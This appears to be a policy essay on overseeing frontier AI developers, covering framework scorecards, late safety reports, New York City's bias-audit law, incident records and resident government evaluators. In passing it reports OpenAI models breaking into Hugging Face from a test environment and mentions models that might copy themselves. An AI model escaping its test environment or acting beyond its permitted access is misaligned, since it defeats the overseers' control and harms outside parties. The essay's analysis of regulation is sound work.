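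In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about eight commitments the companies made to the US government from 2023 onwards.

| | What it scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | The text of 12 frameworks | 8% to 35% |
| Future of Life Institute | Documents and reported conduct at 8 companies | C+ at best |
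| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence that 16 companies kept their promises | 83% at best, and just over half on average |

These results can't be compared with each other, because each percentage depends on which criteria the scorers choose and how strictly they apply them. The percentages also don't measure how safe a framework is. The results for each criterion are more useful. If a supervisor learns that nearly every framework lacks a stopping point, it knows what to ask all the companies next.

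Scores based on public documents can also be the same whether a company lacks a safeguard or just doesn't disclose it. Eleven of the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored got zero for protecting their model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. Some may have had poor security, and others may have withheld details that could help thieves. Unlike an outside scorer, a regulator can ask for those details in confidence.

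A score can also make a company's safeguards look better than they are, because a company can raise its score by hiring a good writer. If legislators or investors start to rely on the scores, the documents will probably improve faster than the safeguards, as European banks' plans might after the ECB shares its examples of good practice. None of these reviews has a comparison group of similar companies without frameworks, so they can't show whether writing a framework made a company safer.

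### Promises kept and broken

The best evidence that safety frameworks sometimes change what companies do comes from cases where a model may have reached one of its developer's own thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra security and stronger filters against questions about weapons, because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold in its policy. In July OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent because of biological dangers. Both companies spent money on these measures and accepted that the filters would block some harmless questions.

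In both cases, though, the company set the threshold, ran the tests and reported the result. It might also have added the filters even without a framework, to avoid a scandal. About a week before the release of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves its stricter security had to stop, removing some sophisticated insiders. The change may have been reasonable, but anyone who checked only whether Anthropic met its standard on release day would have missed it.

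Developers were also late in keeping other promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in February 2025, and some missed the date. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but didn't publish a safety document until 16 April, 22 days later. Google said the model was still experimental. When a danger moves fast, three weeks is a long time for people to be using a model without a safety report.

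How late developers publish their safety reports would be a good first test of whether the laws matter. SB 53 requires a report by the day a model is released, and the release and report dates are public for most important models. Researchers could compare the delays in 2025 with those in 2026, model by model. Shorter delays wouldn't prove that safety tests had improved, and companies might have been speeding up anyway. But if the delays haven't shrunk, the law has probably not achieved much else either.

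Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told US senators in September that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies follow even their own commitments. That is a little too strong, since outsiders did notice from public documents that reports were missing and that the security standard had become narrower. But they had no way to see whether a filter worked or who could copy the weights.

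### New York City's audits of hiring algorithms

New York City has more experience than most places in enforcing an AI law that depends on documents. Since July 2023, employers there that use software to help decide whom to hire or promote have had to get the software independently audited for bias each year, publish a summary of the audit and warn applicants. Fines run from $500 to $1,500.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit summaries for 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices to applicants for 13 (about 3 percent). The researchers came from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society.

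The low numbers don't prove that 95 percent of the employers broke the law. The law covers only software that replaces or substantially helps a person's decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its software does. An employer that uses no such software has nothing to publish, and from outside it looks the same as one that has decided to ignore the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Another flaw in the law is that an employer whose audit reveals bias may prefer to withhold the audit and risk a small fine, so the published audits may well be the ones that found the least bias.

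The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, but *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (New York State Comptroller, 2025) found that the responsible department had received only two in two years. Applicants can't easily complain about software they don't know about. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

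That last comparison is the most useful finding for other regulators, because two reviews of the same companies came to such different conclusions. The department had collected the evidence but either lacked the expertise to interpret it or didn't look hard enough. Some of the 16 "possible" cases may be false alarms, but probably not all of them.

The laws for advanced AI avoid some of these problems. They cover a few well-known companies, and a developer above the computing threshold can't easily pretend that the law doesn't apply. But under these laws, too, a regulator mostly sees what the company decides to report. A company files an incident notice only if it recognises an incident and judges it serious enough to report.

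### The records an AI regulator would miss most

AI regulators are only starting to collect records, so missing a round sets them back more than it would a bank supervisor with years of earlier questionnaires. If a new danger forces them to postpone some of their work, three kinds of record seem worth protecting.

The first is incident counts, including near misses. The Commission had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, which it would already have known from a working system of routine reports. Counts are hard to interpret without some measure of use. Suppose a company reports four incidents in one quarter and eight in the next. If its AI agents worked one million hours in the first quarter and four million in the second, the number of incidents per hour has halved.

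Small counts also fluctuate by chance. A company that averages four incidents a quarter will have eight or more in about one quarter in twenty, even if nothing has changed. With six companies reporting every quarter, a regulator should expect about one such false alarm a year. The regulator needs several quarters of data to tell a false alarm from a real increase, which is a strong reason to keep collecting the data during an emergency.

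Evaluation results are harder to keep consistent, because developers replace a test once their models pass it easily. If a company uses a new test of hacking skill for each model, nobody can tell whether a lower score means a safer model or a harder test. A regulator could require every developer to run a few unchanged tests on each new model, alongside any others it chooses. This would take the company little time, since it will be running tests anyway. The open letter in Uuk's newsletter calls for the EU to be able to verify such results, along with how much computing power a company used, because the heaviest duties now depend on what companies declare about themselves.

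The third kind of record concerns models that a company uses internally, whether or not it later releases them. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, so a report due at release could have arrived too late to help. California's quarterly summary covers internal use, while the EU's model reports centre on release. If California had to postpone something, the summary should be among the last things it postpones, even though it resembles ordinary paperwork more than any other filing does. The summary would be more useful if it included a few numbers, such as how many unreleased models can run programs or reach the internet without a person approving each step.

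The EU also requires AI developers to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. These filings matter to authors and publishers, but they could wait a few months without leaving the AI Office unaware of a dangerous model.

### Government evaluators inside the company

The draft SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the US House of Representatives, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two rival bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, which would rely on independent organisations to do the checking. All three bills would let the government block dangerous models.

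The SAFE AI Act would still require documents. Its sponsors' announcement, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), also promises mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties. Jacobs argues that the companies currently "write their own rules" while their models hack other firms. Under the Act, somebody in the building could also compare the framework with what engineers do.

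A resident evaluator would have seen several of the problems above more easily. Someone reading a company's report in Brussels learns that the company has a filter, while a resident can try to get past it. A resident can also ask an engineer why last week's test disappeared from the results, and hear about a near miss that the company decided wasn't serious enough to report. Because residents are already there when a threat accelerates, the regulator doesn't have to spend the first month arranging access.

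Other industries have long used resident inspectors. American nuclear power plants have government inspectors on site, and the largest American banks have examiners who work there full-time. But residents need expertise that most American meat inspectors lacked when they had to judge a meat plant's safety plan. Residents may also come to see things as the company does, since they eat lunch with its staff and may hope to work there. For this reason, the nuclear regulator limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant. Moving evaluators between AI companies would also let them compare the companies.

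A team of four at each of six companies would take 24 specialists, two-thirds of the EU's evaluation unit. Six people could read the same companies' frameworks in a few weeks, but the regulator would still need someone to check whether the companies' claims were true. Weak evidence from banking suggests that banks that lagged on security spent more on it mainly where supervisors followed up, and nothing in the evidence on AI developers suggests that they need less follow-up.

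Salaries make the shortage worse, because a government that wants resident evaluators will have to compete for them with the companies they would evaluate. Of the writers and advisers behind *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, one Anthropic and one OpenAI.

Outside auditors are the cheaper alternative and may be in place sooner. Under an accord with the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord isn't binding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The Massachusetts senate has passed a requirement for independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk, as part of a larger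 bill. The house's version of the bill omits the requirement, and the two chambers must agree on a bill by 5 January, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*.

Who pays these auditors matters a lot. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill would also require an evaluator that found an imminent danger to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The condition on payment is sensible but doesn't go far enough, because an evaluator that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did. The companies could still pay if the regulator chose the evaluator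 and repeated some of the tests.

The SAFE AI Act's great weakness is timing. The government could halt a dangerous model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, the resident evaluators might not arrive until July 2028. Until then, regulators will have to rely on documents and whatever access they can negotiate, so they can't assume that resident evaluators will soon replace document review.

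### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Most of the evidence on supervision comes from fields with hundreds or thousands of firms. A regulator with six frameworks to compare can still spot an omission, but it can't tell much about what is normal. The developers also read one another's frameworks, so they may share a mistaken assumption, such as that a model will behave after release as it did in testing.

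Small numbers also limit what anyone can learn about the regulator's own methods. The regulator could choose at random which promised measures to check at each company. That would show whether checks make companies keep their promises, but not whether the promises prevent disasters.

The lack of a record also makes it hard for a regulator to correct a developer's risk estimates. A bank examiner who reads that a bank could lose a fifth of its deposits in a week can look up how fast other banks lost theirs. No such history exists for an AI model that copies itself or helps to design a weapon, and a developer's estimate of these risks may be careful and still be wrong by a factor of ten. Near misses such as the Hugging Face break-in are therefore unusually valuable, and a regulator should spend more time on each one than its modest damage would seem to justify.

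Banks' risks usually change slowly enough for a yearly form to be useful, though Silicon Valley Bank's changed faster. An AI developer's main risk can change when it finishes a new model. If it finishes one every three months and reviews its framework once a year, on average two new models will have appeared since the last review, and the tests in the framework may suit neither. For most of this work, a regulator would do better to ask for an update when a model passes a set level of capability, or when the company first lets it work unsupervised on its own systems, than on a fixed date, while still collecting the quarterly numbers in between.
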